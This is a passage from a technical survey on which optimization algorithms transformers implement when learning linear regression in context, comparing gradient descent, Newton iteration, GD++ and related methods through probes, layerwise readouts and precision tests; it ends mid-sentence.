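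They then trained reverse probes, which predict the hidden states from $w$ and $w^2$. They used these probes to change the hidden states to match a weight of 0.5, whatever weight the examples implied, and divided the network's prediction by the input to find the weight it had used. The change worked as intended in 4 of the 25 networks, worked partly in 5, and failed in 16. In networks that encoded the square, the resulting weights included both 0.5 and −0.5, as one would expect if the later layers use $w^2$, which does not contain the sign of $w$.

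The 4 successes are strong evidence that those networks use the encoded weight. The 16 failures are harder to interpret, because a network may hold copies of $w$ that the intervention missed, or may never compute $w$ at all. Kantamneni and colleagues give an example of how a network could predict without computing $w$. After one pair $(x_1,y_1)$, it can predict the next label as $(y_1/x_1)\,x_2$, which computes the weight first, or as $(x_2/x_1)\,y_1$, which gives the same answer without it. Linear attention works in the second way, since it multiplies each label by the similarity between its input and the query, so the absence of a readable weight is no evidence against gradient descent.

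In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) had one transformer compress the examples into a short vector and a second network predict the label from only this vector and the query. A linear readout recovered the true regression weights from the vector with high accuracy, although the networks had not been trained to produce them.

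On data from the training distribution, this model predicted about as well as an ordinary transformer. When the queries came from a distribution three times as wide, both became much worse. Mittal and colleagues then replaced the second network with an exact dot product between the query and a linear readout of the vector, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the wide queries largely recovered. The original model had extracted the right weights, but its way of applying them worked only in the training range. All the textbook algorithms apply their weights with a dot product, so a network can contain the correct $w$ and still not run any of them from start to finish.

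In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary transformer's own later layers in place of a probe. They trained a three-layer GPT-2 model on 6-dimensional regression with up to 63 examples, starting every prompt with a placeholder token. They then copied the hidden state at a label's position in one prompt to the placeholder's position in another prompt that contained only a query. If the network can then predict the query's label, the copied state must carry the weights in a form the later layers can use.

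With the copied state, the network had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing without any examples. The copied state worked best when it came from the second of the three layers. This is better evidence than a successful probe that the network uses the information in the state. However, the network still predicted less well than it did with the examples in its prompt, so a single hidden state does not contain everything the network normally uses.

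Yang and colleagues also found a second-layer head in which each label's position attends mostly to itself and the previous label. They interpret this as a running estimate that the network updates with each new example. Other heads must gather information from more distant examples, because three layers of such links would carry it across only a few.

The effect faded in deeper networks. With four or more layers, no single layer stood out, and in an ordinary eight-layer network the copied state did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues then trained eight-layer networks with an extra loss that rewarded good predictions from the copied state. When they applied this loss at a middle or late layer, the copied state worked almost as well as a full set of examples, and the networks' normal accuracy stayed about the same. So networks of the same size can solve regression about equally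 well whether or not they gather the weights in a single hidden state. A probe or intervention that works on one trained network may fail on another that makes similar predictions.

### Probes in transformers for tables

Several studies from 2026 apply these methods to larger transformers that predict one column of a table from the others. One such model, TabPFN v2, was trained on synthetic tables with many kinds of relations and predicts the missing values in a new table in context. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave it tables generated by $z=\alpha x+\beta y$ and tried to read the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from its hidden states.

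When Gupta, Sethi and Kumar ran the model on many separate tables and trained one probe on all the results, the probe failed even on its training data. They then combined the tables into one, with an extra column showing which pair of coefficients applied to each row. This time the probe succeeded, and its accuracy rose sharply at layer 6. They warn that the probe may just be identifying each row's group and returning that group's memorized coefficients. The probes of Akyürek and colleagues passed a harder test, because each prompt had a different random weight vector and the probes had to work on new vectors.

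Larger probes did worse than simple ones on TabPFN v2, which Gupta, Sethi and Kumar take as a sign that the model stores the coefficients linearly. The linear probe's success is better evidence of this. A larger probe can represent anything that a linear one can, so its lower score mostly shows that it was harder to train or overfitted.

Linear probes can also miss information that a model has. In TabPFN v2, the probes recovered the final answer from layer 5 onwards, about three layers before the model's own output layer could. In TabICLv2, a similar model, they failed at every layer. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the probes explained at most 7% of the variance in the target, averaged over 10 datasets, while the model's own predictions explained about 80%. TabICLv2 computes its output with a nonlinear network, so its last layers do not need to hold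 the answer in linear form.

Attention patterns can mislead in a similar way. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a newer version, TabPFN-2.5, on the function $y=ab+c$. Two heads in the first layer concentrated their attention on a few inputs to the same degree. Removing one changed the predictions about five times as much as removing any head outside that layer, but removing the other had almost no effect. They also looked for a direction in the hidden states that would improve the predictions when added to them, but directions computed from one set of rows made almost no difference on another. These experiments cover only attention between columns, whereas a regression algorithm must also combine information from different rows.

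## Newton-like convergence in a 12-layer transformer

In 2023, Fu and colleagues measured how quickly a deep transformer approaches the least-squares answer, which probes of its hidden states cannot show. They read a prediction out of every layer and found how many steps of each textbook algorithm gave the most similar result. They concluded that the network converges at about the same rate as the iterative Newton method and exponentially faster than gradient descent. Their explanation is the main rival to the gradient descent account. The result makes it very unlikely that each layer performs one plain gradient step, but it does not single out Newton's method, because GD++ converges at a similar rate.

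### Matching layers to algorithm steps

Fu and colleagues used the same model and training setup as Garg and colleagues: a GPT-2 architecture with 12 layers and 8 heads per layer, standard Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, and up to 40 noiseless examples. Only the last layer of this network has a readout, so they froze the trained network and trained a new linear readout for each layer. This gave them 12 predictions for every query.

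They then used two measures to compare each layer with an algorithm stopped after a given number of steps. The first is the cosine similarity between the vector of the network's errors as the number of examples grows and the corresponding vector for the algorithm. The second compares implicit weight vectors, as Akyürek and colleagues had done. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps that gave the highest similarity. If the network and the algorithm converge at the same rate, this number should rise by about the same amount with each layer.

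The similarity values are hard to interpret on their own. In layers 1 and 2, the implicit weight vector has a similarity of about zero with Newton's, so the readout has recovered nothing about the true weights. The errors still have a similarity of 0.92 with those of one Newton iteration, because predictions close to zero leave errors close to the negative of the labels, and Newton's errors are much the same after one iteration.

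Every converged method scores well in the last layers, because even least squares makes large errors with fewer than 20 examples and all these methods share those errors. Only the rate of progress from layer to layer distinguishes the methods. The implicit weights of layer 12 are slightly closer to gradient descent after several hundred steps (0.978) than to Newton's method (0.974).

### How far each layer gets

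The table lists the best matches by error similarity, based on the published values. Where it gives a range, all the step counts in that range fit equally well to three decimal places. The first entries for gradient descent are coarse because the published grid includes only 1 step and multiples of 50.

| Layer | Newton iterations | Conjugate gradient steps | Gradient descent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
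| 3 | 2 | 1 | under 50 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | under 100 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | under 100 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | under 100 |
| 7 | 14 | 12–18 | about 200 |
| 8 | 16–19 | 24–34 | 400–1,000 |
| 9 | 20 | 37 or more | 900 or more |

Each layer from 3 to 9 makes about as much progress as three Newton iterations, while the number of gradient descent steps needed to match the layers grows exponentially with depth. Layers 10 to 12 add little because the network is already close to the least squares solution. Fu and colleagues suggest that training does little to improve these layers because the remaining error is so small.

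Conjugate gradient uses only gradients, like gradient descent, but chooses each direction and step size to suit the prompt. It needs about $\sqrt\kappa$ steps where gradient descent needs about $\kappa$. Even so, the number of matching steps roughly doubles with every layer. (The entries for layers 8 and 9 depend on rounding errors, because in exact arithmetic conjugate gradient solves a 20-dimensional problem in at most 20 steps.)

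The three columns give largely the same information. In a direction whose eigenvalue is a fraction $r$ of the largest, Newton iteration from $M_0=S/\lambda_{\max}^2$ leaves about $e^{-2^k r^2}$ of the error after $k$ iterations, so it has removed most of the error in directions where $r$ is above about $2^{-k/2}$. Gradient descent does the same for $r$ above about $1/m$ in $m$ steps, and conjugate gradient for $r$ above about $1/m^2$. By this estimate, $k$ Newton iterations should match about $2^{k/2}$ gradient steps and $2^{k/4}$ conjugate gradient steps. That gives 128 and 11 for layer 7, where $k=14$, and 1,024 and 32 for layer 9, where $k=20$. Both pairs are close to the values in the table.

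The matching therefore measures one quantity per layer, the smallest relative eigenvalue that the layer can handle, which shrinks by a factor of about $2^{3/2}\approx2.8$ at each layer. Any method with that property would produce nearly the same table. The number of Newton iterations per layer, three, also depends on the starting point. Newton's method needs half as many iterations to reach the same $r$ if it starts from a multiple of the identity, so each layer would then match about one and a half iterations.

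The pattern persists when the network or the task changes. With one head per layer instead of eight, each layer advances by a little over two Newton iterations. A 24-layer network also converges superlinearly, meaning that the error falls by a larger factor at each successive layer. With label noise of standard deviation 0.1, the layers still match Newton iterations at a constant rate if Newton's method inverts the ridge matrix $X^\top X+\lambda I$ instead of $X^\top X$.

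Fu and colleagues also tried BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse curvature from successive gradients. It matches the transformer about as well as Newton's method does, with a steady number of steps per layer from layer 6 to layer 11. Limited-memory BFGS, which keeps only the most recent updates, and conjugate gradient both converge more slowly than the transformer. The difference between BFGS and conjugate gradient may be partly due to the implementation. On a quadratic loss like this one, the two methods take exactly the same steps if BFGS starts from the identity matrix, both use the best possible step size, and there are no rounding errors.

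### Badly conditioned inputs

In a harder experiment, Fu and colleagues gave half the directions of the input distribution a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, which made the condition number 100. They drew new random directions for every prompt.

The final layers of a network trained on this data match about 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needs about 2,000 steps to get equally close. A 12-layer network taking roughly one plain gradient step per layer could not take that many. Progress is fastest between layers 4 and 7, where each layer advances by about four Newton iterations.

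The random directions also rule out storing one preconditioner in the weights, which is the solution a single layer of linear attention learns. Averaged over prompts, all directions have the same variance, so there is no average imbalance for a stored matrix to correct. The network has to compute the preconditioning from each prompt's own examples. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, and it counts against both fixed preconditioners and plain gradient descent.

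Twenty-one iterations of Newton's method are also about the best match for the last layers on the easy data. The same number leaves more error on the hard data, because Newton's method needs about 13 more iterations when the condition number is 100 times as large. A network with a fixed number of layers would also have more error on the hard data, since it cannot add iterations for a difficult prompt.

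### Running Newton's method in k + 8 layers

Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run Newton's method exactly by constructing one that performs $k$ iterations in $k+8$ layers. Three layers set up the starting estimate, each of the next $k$ layers performs one iteration, and the last five layers turn the result into a prediction.

Newton's method has to keep a $d\times d$ matrix $M$, which seems to require a very large hidden state. The construction avoids this by storing the vector $Mx_j$ next to $x_j$ in the token of each example. In the attention layer, $Mx_j$ serves as both key and value, and $x_t$ serves as the query. Leaving out constant factors, the head computes

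$$\sum_j (Mx_j)(Mx_j)^\top x_t = MSM\,x_t .$$

This is the product that the Newton update subtracts. The layer subtracts half of it from $Mx_t$, and the feed-forward network doubles the result, which gives $(2M-MSM)\,x_t$. No token holds the whole matrix, so the hidden state only has to grow in proportion to $d$. This would explain how networks with hidden states too small for a $d\times d$ matrix could still use a matrix method. In the paper's own tests with 20-dimensional inputs, networks with a hidden size of 32 or 64 came close to least squares and smaller ones did not. But gradient descent also needs only a few vectors of length $d$, so hidden size does not distinguish the two methods.

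Unlike the trained network, the construction has no causal mask in its iteration layers, and their attention uses ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) instead of softmax. With a mask, each position sees a different set of examples and so a different $S$, and Fu and colleagues only sketch how the proof might extend to that case. A 12-layer network built this way would perform four Newton iterations, while the trained one matches about 20. The theorem shows that a transformer can implement Newton's method, but the trained network must be doing something more efficient than this construction.

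### Polynomial degree and the speed of GD++

Fu and colleagues explain the gap between Newton's method and gradient descent by counting powers of $S$. Each gradient step multiplies by $S$ once, so $k$ steps produce powers up to about $k$. Each Newton iteration multiplies the current estimate by itself, which roughly doubles its degree. Starting from $M_0=\alpha S$, the estimate $M_k$ is a polynomial in $S$ of degree $2^{k+1}-1$.

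The degree grows even faster with GD++, because each layer triples the degree of the transformed eigenvalues. The table compares the degree of the remaining error, assuming one step or iteration per layer.

| Layers | Gradient descent | Newton iteration | GD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 64 | 121 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,048 | 29,524 |

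A high-degree polynomial makes fast convergence possible but does not guarantee it, because convergence also depends on the coefficients. Layer 7 of the trained network matches 14 Newton iterations, whose error is a polynomial of degree 32,768. It also matches 12 to 18 conjugate gradient steps, which need only degree 12 to 18 because their polynomial is nearly the best one for each prompt. Comparing GD++ with Newton's method therefore requires a convergence rate as well as a degree.

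Vladymyrov and colleagues supply one. They prove that for suitable values of $\gamma$ and the step size, GD++ reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ in about $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ layers, up to constant factors. This is the same form as the rate of Newton's method. Their proof sets $\gamma$ at each layer to one third of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue. The condition number then changes to

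$$\kappa' = \kappa\,\frac{4/9}{\bigl(1-\tfrac{1}{3\kappa}\bigr)^2}.$$

When $\kappa$ is large, each layer multiplies it by about 4/9. Once $\kappa=1+\delta$ with $\delta$ small, the next value is about $1+\tfrac34\delta^2$, so the excess over 1 is roughly squared at every layer. Starting from $\kappa=30$, the successive values are 13.6, 6.4, 3.2, 1.75, 1.19, 1.02 and 1.0003. After these seven layers, a single gradient step on the transformed data solves the problem almost exactly.

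While the condition number is large, this schedule lowers it by a factor of 2.25 per layer. The trained GD++ layer of von Oswald and colleagues, which has a larger $\gamma$, lowered it from 80 to 16, a factor of 5. The measurements on the 12-layer network imply a factor of 2.8 per layer, which is between the two. GD++ could therefore produce the pattern that Fu and colleagues observed, but they did not include it in their comparisons.

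Trained networks can reach such speeds with GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained GD++ models with one to seven layers. On noiseless problems, the models' errors were 1.8, 0.34, 0.019, 0.0001, 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2.7 × 10⁻¹², respectively. Up to the fifth layer, each added layer reduced the error by a larger factor than the one before, from about 5 to about 900. Plain gradient descent with a fixed step size would reduce the error in the slowest direction by a roughly constant factor per step.

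### Whether GD++ is a second-order method

A second-order method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. GD++ takes gradient steps like a first-order method, but on inputs it has transformed with $X^\top X$, which is the curvature for squared error. Its convergence rate is like that of Newton's method.

The algebra also brings the two together. Lutz and colleagues point out that if one rescales the data matrix $A$ after each layer so that its largest singular value is 1, the change to the inputs with $\gamma=1/3$ becomes

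$$A\leftarrow\tfrac12\,(3I-AA^\top)A ,$$

a textbook Newton–Schulz iteration. It is not the same one that Fu and colleagues used. Theirs converges to the inverse of $S$, while this one moves all the nonzero singular values of the data towards 1, so that no inversion remains to be done. GD++ and the iterative Newton method are therefore close relatives, and asking which of them a network "really" runs is partly a question of which quantities it stores.

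Fu and colleagues cite theorems showing that no method based on gradients alone can achieve the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as Newton's method, and infer that the network uses second-order information. Those theorems cover methods that use the gradient of one fixed function at every step. They don't cover GD++, which changes the data, and therefore the function, between steps. The inference still holds, but the network could obtain second-order information without estimating an inverse.

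Fu and colleagues accept most of this. They claim only that transformers "(approximately) implement some second-order method", not that the network runs Newton's method in particular. In a footnote, they cite the result of Vladymyrov and colleagues as support. They also changed the paper's title. In the 2023 title, transformers learn "higher-order optimization methods", while the title of the version published at NeurIPS in 2024 refers to second-order convergence *rates*, which is closer to what they measured.

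### What a retrained readout can add

The layerwise comparison depends on readouts that are not part of the original network. Each readout is the linear combination of hidden-state components that best predicts the label, so its prediction may be more accurate than any estimate the network itself has formed by that layer.

Suppose a network takes two gradient steps and keeps both predictions. Each step halves the error in one direction and reduces it by 10% in another. The first prediction recovers 50% and 10% of the right answer in the two directions, and the second recovers 75% and 19%. A readout that subtracts 28 times the first prediction from 20 times the second recovers exactly 100% in both. Someone who looked only at this readout would conclude that the network had solved the problem in two layers, although two gradient steps leave 81% of the error in the second direction.

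Real prompts have many different eigenvalues, so one fixed combination can't work this well on all of them. A readout also can't raise the degree of the stored quantities it adds up. If each layer took one plain gradient step, a readout at layer 7 could produce a polynomial of degree 7 at most. Conjugate gradient is close to the best such polynomial for every prompt, but layer 7 of the trained network matches 12 to 18 conjugate gradient steps. Retrained readouts may therefore exaggerate each layer's progress, but they probably can't make one gradient step per layer look this fast.

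Fu and colleagues also ran the procedure on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads the examples one at a time and summarizes them in a limited memory. A readout trained on its first layer predicted as well as the full 10-layer model. The transformer's steady improvement therefore comes from its layers, since retraining readouts did not produce it in the LSTM. The LSTM's errors most resembled those of online gradient descent, which takes one step per example and gradually loses information about earlier ones.

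Like the probes in the previous section, a readout can show that a layer contains enough information for a prediction of a certain quality, but not that the next layer starts from that prediction. An iterative algorithm requires that dependence, because each step refines the previous estimate. One could test for it by changing the estimate in a middle layer and checking whether later layers correct it at the expected rate.

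### Higher-order Newton methods and momentum

Linear attention has also produced a close match to Newton's method. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared trained models with a family of Newton iterations. The usual method squares the error of the inverse at each iteration, the third-order version cubes it, and higher-order versions raise it to correspondingly higher powers. The researchers trained models with one to six layers of linear attention on 50 examples in 10 dimensions, then plotted the prediction as they varied only the first coordinate of a query.

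Within the range seen in training, the predictions fell between those of second-order and third-order Newton iteration with the same number of steps. Giannou and colleagues explain this by comparing the highest power of a symmetric matrix that each method can reach. Linear attention can reach the third power in one layer and the ninth in two. In one and two steps, second-order Newton iteration reaches powers 3 and 7, and the third-order version reaches 5 and 17. The explanation fits their curves, but it would fit GD++ equally well, since GD++ also triples the degree at each layer.

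For queries far outside the training range, the model's predictions were no longer linear in the query, and Giannou and colleagues conclude that it had not learned the underlying linear function. Newton iterations of any order make predictions that are linear in the query, so the model matches them only on inputs similar to its training data. Models with layer normalization also failed on the distant queries, and five layers did better than 7, 10 or 12.

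Their constructions are more general than their experiments. One runs $T$ Newton iterations for linear regression in $T+3$ layers of linear attention. Another approximates Newton's method for logistic regression, where the curvature changes at every step, so the network has to invert a new matrix each time. This second construction needs at least 11 layers per step.

Trained transformers reached a low logistic loss in far fewer layers than the construction needs. But their training targets were the solutions that Newton's method finds, and any method that minimizes the same loss reaches the same solutions. The result is evidence that transformers can find the solution quickly, not that they use Newton's method to do it. In Zhang and Cao's logistic experiments, a single softmax layer learned normalized gradient descent, a first-order method.

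Training can also produce a method that is faster than gradient descent but uses no second-order information. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies transformers that generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that the model feeds back into its input. It proves that a two-stage training procedure leads these transformers to take steps close to those of the heavy-ball method, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new gradient step. With well-chosen constants, this momentum reduces the number of steps needed from about $\kappa$ to about $\sqrt\kappa$.

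The model learned the acceleration without being trained to imitate the heavy-ball method. For an approximation error of $\varepsilon$, the theorem requires the numbers of examples and dimensions to grow faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$, although a crude approximation is enough to preserve the faster rate. The heavy-ball method multiplies by $S$ only once per step, so its degree in $S$ grows in proportion to the number of steps, as in plain gradient descent. At one step per layer, it could not converge as fast as the 12-layer network.

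## Tests of precision and rescaled data

Besides its convergence rate, gradient descent has two properties that a true copy would share. Each step brings it closer to the exact answer until rounding errors limit its precision, and it works equally well on labels of any size. Liu and colleagues tested trained transformers for both properties and found neither. These results rule out exact copies of the textbook algorithms. It is harder to tell whether the networks run an inexact version, because a network that has clearly learned the gradient step can fail the same tests.

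### Error that stops falling with depth

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to output the weight vector from 20 noiseless examples in 5 dimensions, which determine it completely. Their calculations used 32-bit numbers, which have a relative precision of about $10^{-7}$, so the lowest squared error they could expect was about $10^{-14}$.

If each layer performs a step of an iterative method, deeper networks should keep getting more accurate. At first they improved faster than gradient descent, in line with the Newton-like rates Fu and colleagues had measured. But networks with 64 layers were hardly more accurate than those with 32. The lowest error was about $10^{-8}$, almost a million times the limit.

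A shortage of layers doesn't explain this. Random problems of this size typically have a condition number $\kappa$ below 10. At $\kappa=9$, gradient descent with the best fixed step size multiplies the squared error by at most 0.64 at each step. The error therefore reaches $10^{-8}$ after about 40 steps and the rounding limit after about 70. A 64-layer network taking one such step per layer would have an error far below $10^{-8}$.

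### Labels ten times as large

For the second test, Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on matrices with singular values between 1 and 5. They then drew larger true weights, which made the labels larger, but kept the input distribution the same. The speed of gradient descent depends only on the inputs, so the same number of steps still works. Increasing the scale of the weights tenfold raised the transformer's mean squared error by a factor of $10^8$.

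Rescaling the labels is a better test than rescaling the inputs, because even a layer that takes a gradient step fails when the inputs are rescaled. Gradient descent from zero, GD++, Newton iteration and ridge regression with a fixed penalty all multiply the labels by a matrix that depends only on the inputs. If the labels are ten times as large, these methods' predictions and errors are too, so their squared error grows by a factor of 100. The transformer's error grew a million times more than that, so it cannot be running any of these methods exactly.

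The answer may still be roughly right. An error that starts at $10^{-8}$ ends at 1, but the average squared weight is now 100, so a network with these errors would typically be off by about 10%.

### Multiplication with softmax attention

Liu and colleagues traced the lack of precision to multiplication. They broke gradient descent and Newton's method into three operations: copying data between positions, applying a fixed linear map, and multiplying numbers from the prompt with each other. They trained separate transformers on each operation. Two-layer transformers copied data and applied linear maps with an error of about $10^{-8}$, but for multiplication the error was still $10^{-6}$ with eight layers. In two-layer models, more heads, a larger hidden state and a wider feed-forward network helped little.

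They also prove that one layer of causal softmax attention with a single head cannot square its inputs exactly. Doubling a large input quadruples its square but can at most double the output of softmax attention, because that output is a weighted average of values that are linear in the input. Adding heads, layers or ReLU feed-forward networks doesn't remove this limit, because each component's output also grows at most in proportion to its input. A standard transformer can therefore multiply only approximately and over a limited range. For example, the pairs of opposite heads in a single softmax layer approximate a gradient step only while the attention scores are small.

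This explains why accuracy should have a limit, but not why that limit is $10^{-8}$ on familiar problems. Within a bounded range, a large enough transformer can approximate multiplication to any desired accuracy. The error also depends on training length, and it fell by two to three orders of magnitude when Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on multiplication for 100 million steps instead of 100,000.

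An iterative method can also tolerate imprecise multiplication in its early steps, because later steps correct the errors and only those made near the end remain in the answer. The error on an isolated multiplication task therefore doesn't directly determine the error on the whole regression problem.

### Networks trained on single gradient steps

Linear attention and gated convolution can both multiply exactly. Gated convolution multiplies the features at each position by a learned weighted sum of features from other positions. Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks of each kind on a simpler task, computing the gradient from the examples and a current estimate of the weights.

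Both networks reached an average squared error of about $10^{-13}$. Liu and colleagues then put each network into a hand-written loop that repeatedly subtracted a multiple of the network's output from the estimate. The loop converged to the right weights with an error of about $10^{-12}$.

Ordinary training could not reach this level of precision, even though the networks can represent the gradient exactly. The loss stopped improving while the gradients and the learning rate were still above zero. Each training step uses a random batch of problems, and at that level the gradients from different batches pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate when the gradients disagreed and lowered it when they agreed. They also averaged the updates over time, which alone reduced the final error by a factor of up to 100,000.

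Adding back feed-forward networks and layer normalization raised the error on the gradient task by a factor of up to a million. Without them, gated convolutions could learn up to four gradient steps at once, with an error of $3\times10^{-10}$, but training deeper networks became unstable.

Training on the complete regression problem did not give high precision. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax attention with gated convolution in the standard architecture, the small models did no better than transformers, and the largest had errors 100 times those of transformers with the same number of parameters. The ability to multiply exactly is therefore not enough for high precision. However, this comparison kept the other parts of the standard architecture, which also limit precision.

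The success on single steps shows that a network can learn the gradient when trained to output it. This is not evidence that training on regression alone would lead to gradient descent, because the researchers supplied both the target for each step and the loop. But training on regression alone can reach high precision if the weights are tightly constrained, as in the GD++ models of Vladymyrov and colleagues.

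When the labels grew, the gated convolution trained on single steps lost about 10,000 times less accuracy than the 12-layer transformer. Linear attention, also trained on single steps, did about as badly as the transformer, and its loop diverged once the weights were more than four times their usual size.

A possible reason is that three layers of linear attention can produce terms that multiply up to 27 input quantities, compared with 8 for three gated convolutions. Training can leave behind unwanted terms that are too small to affect the loss. If every factor becomes four times as large, a product of 8 factors grows about 65,000-fold, while a product of 27 grows about $10^{16}$-fold.

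This linear attention network had learned the gradient almost as precisely as rounding allows, but it still failed on larger labels. So the same failure in a transformer doesn't show that what it learned is unrelated to gradient descent.

### Precision and the training loss

The plateau at $10^{-8}$ is also weak evidence against an iterative algorithm, because the remaining error provides almost no training signal. On problems where always predicting zero gives a loss of about 1, eliminating that error would lower the loss by only $10^{-8}$. Random differences between batches can easily hide such a small gain. The experiments on single gradient steps support this explanation, since training stalled in those experiments even when the network could represent the answer exactly.

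A network can also follow a recognizable algorithm without being very precise. Lutz and colleagues extracted an update rule from a network that had a far larger error than the deep transformers whose algorithm is in doubt.

### Accuracy inside and outside the training range

A network might run an approximate algorithm that works only on numbers like those in its training data. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, give the most detailed evidence on this, although they interpret their results as a failure to learn an algorithm. They trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials of one variable, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. They then drew the coefficients from a range $\sigma$ times as wide, without changing the inputs.

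The table gives the mean squared error for straight lines. If a method's predictions scale in proportion to the labels, its error should be 4 times the original at $\sigma=2$ and 100 times at $\sigma=10$.

| Model | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2$ | $\sigma=3$ | $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 27 |
| Retrained without final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 36 |
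| Retrained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 30 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.000022 | 0.000094 | 0.00021 | 0.0023 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

Least squares is exact at every $\sigma$ tested. Kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel and the hybrid in the last row both follow the expected pattern closely. The hybrid uses a transformer to compute features from the inputs and an exact ridge formula to fit them to the labels. The ordinary transformer's error is about 1,000 times too large at $\sigma=2$, and at $\sigma=10$ it is about 65% of the error from always predicting zero.

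Part of the cause is that GPT-2 models normalize the hidden state just before the readout. Naim and colleagues prove that this keeps the prediction within fixed limits, so such a network must fail on large enough labels whatever its earlier layers compute. But retraining without this step hardly changed the results, so the normalization was not merely clipping correct answers.

Retraining with linear attention didn't help either, so an inability to multiply exactly in the attention layers cannot fully explain the failure on larger labels.

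Naim and colleagues propose that accuracy also falls because attention concentrates on too few examples. When the query moved far outside the training range, first-layer attention effectively covered only about two positions. This evidence is weaker because the measurement changed only the query, whereas the tests in the table changed the labels and not the inputs. Making attention less concentrated, either after training or throughout it, also failed to restore accuracy.

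Most of the results are consistent with an approximate procedure that works over a limited range. When Naim and colleagues trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, the error stayed at or below 0.05 up to $\sigma=6$, but widening the training range raised the error at $\sigma=1$ from 0.000009 to 0.01. They also trained on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested on inputs between −1 and 0. Accuracy fell sharply, although the test inputs were no larger in magnitude. Least squares would work equally well on both intervals, but an approximation learned only from positive inputs need not work on negative ones.

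They also tried dividing the labels in each prompt by their own scale and multiplying the prediction by that scale. This helped at large $\sigma$ but raised the error at $\sigma=1$ to 0.10. Dividing by $\sigma$ instead would return every prompt to the training distribution, so the original network's error at $\sigma=10$ would be 100 times its usual 0.000009, or 0.0009. The network can therefore solve these problems when they are rescaled, but it does not rescale them itself.

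### Inputs chosen to cause errors

Random rescaling may miss differences that appear only on unusual prompts. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences by altering a few examples in a prompt so that one model would give a particular wrong answer. They then checked whether other models gave the same wrong answer, as models that run the same algorithm mostly should.

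Small transformers, with three or six layers, tended to fail on the same prompts when they differed only in their random seed. Larger models' failures overlapped much less, although their accuracy on ordinary prompts was similar. Two networks that give different answers to the same prompt cannot both be running the same exact algorithm on it. An algorithm that matches one large network on unusual inputs may therefore be little evidence of how another works.

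The transformers' errors also overlapped only weakly with those of textbook methods. Prompts that misled one step of gradient descent made the deep transformers less accurate, but did not lead them to the same wrong answer. Least squares and the transformers disagreed more as the intended wrong answer moved further from the correct one. The disagreement was larger on prompts designed to mislead the transformers, which suggests that the transformers have weaknesses that least squares does not.

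These comparisons rule out less than they may seem to. A single gradient step was already an implausible description of a deep network whose predictions nearly match least squares, and Anwar and colleagues did not test GD++, Newton iteration or many steps of gradient descent. Deliberately misleading prompts also magnify small flaws in an approximation. The researchers note that the differences could come from different parameterizations of the same algorithm.

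### Telling an inexact algorithm from a fitted shortcut

A transformer that learned a shortcut fitted to its training data would map familiar prompts to good answers without improving an estimate step by step. Both a shortcut and an inexact algorithm can be accurate in training and fail on other data, so failure alone doesn't show which one the transformer learned, though more specific observations could.

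When an iterative method is stopped early, the remaining error lies mostly in the directions where the inputs vary least. If a network's error has this pattern at every depth and shrinks at the rate the algorithm predicts, that is evidence that the network implements the algorithm, since there is no particular reason to expect the same pattern from a shortcut. If it does implement the algorithm, better training should lower the error at the final plateau without changing the progress made by earlier layers.

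Dividing all the labels in a prompt by four would also be an informative test. In 20 dimensions, a Gaussian weight vector is almost never less than half its typical length, so the model would almost never have seen such prompts in training, even though the numbers are small. An approximation to multiplication that works over a whole range should still work on them, but a shortcut fitted to typical prompts might not.

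The most direct test is to replace a network's supposedly inexact operation with an exact one. If the network runs an algorithm with only that flaw, the change should restore accuracy on unfamiliar data. Lutz and colleagues came close to this test with a rule they extracted from a network. The rule outperformed the network by recomputing a stored constant for each prompt. Naim and colleagues changed normalization and attention and saw no such improvement. But they altered general parts of the architecture rather than a specific step of a proposed algorithm, so their results do not rule out an inexact algorithm.

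## Looped transformers

An ordinary deep transformer has separate weights in every layer, so consecutive layers need not carry out steps of the same algorithm. A looped transformer applies the same block several times. This favors iterative algorithms, which also apply one update repeatedly to its own output. A looped model also has far fewer weights, so it has less room to store a different shortcut for each depth.

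Sharing weights doesn't guarantee an iterative algorithm, because what a block does also depends on its input. The hidden state can carry, for example, a count of the loops so far, which makes the block do something different each time. Even a model that repeats one update may not be using gradient descent. Newton iteration and GD++ with fixed constants also repeat one update, and von Oswald and colleagues' linear models with shared weights learned GD++.

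### Training a softmax block to repeat

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, looped a single layer of the GPT-2 model that Garg and colleagues had used. The looped model has 0.79 million parameters, a twelfth of the original's 9.48 million. If $E$ is the embedded prompt, $F$ the block and $Y_t$ the hidden states after $t$ loops, the model computes

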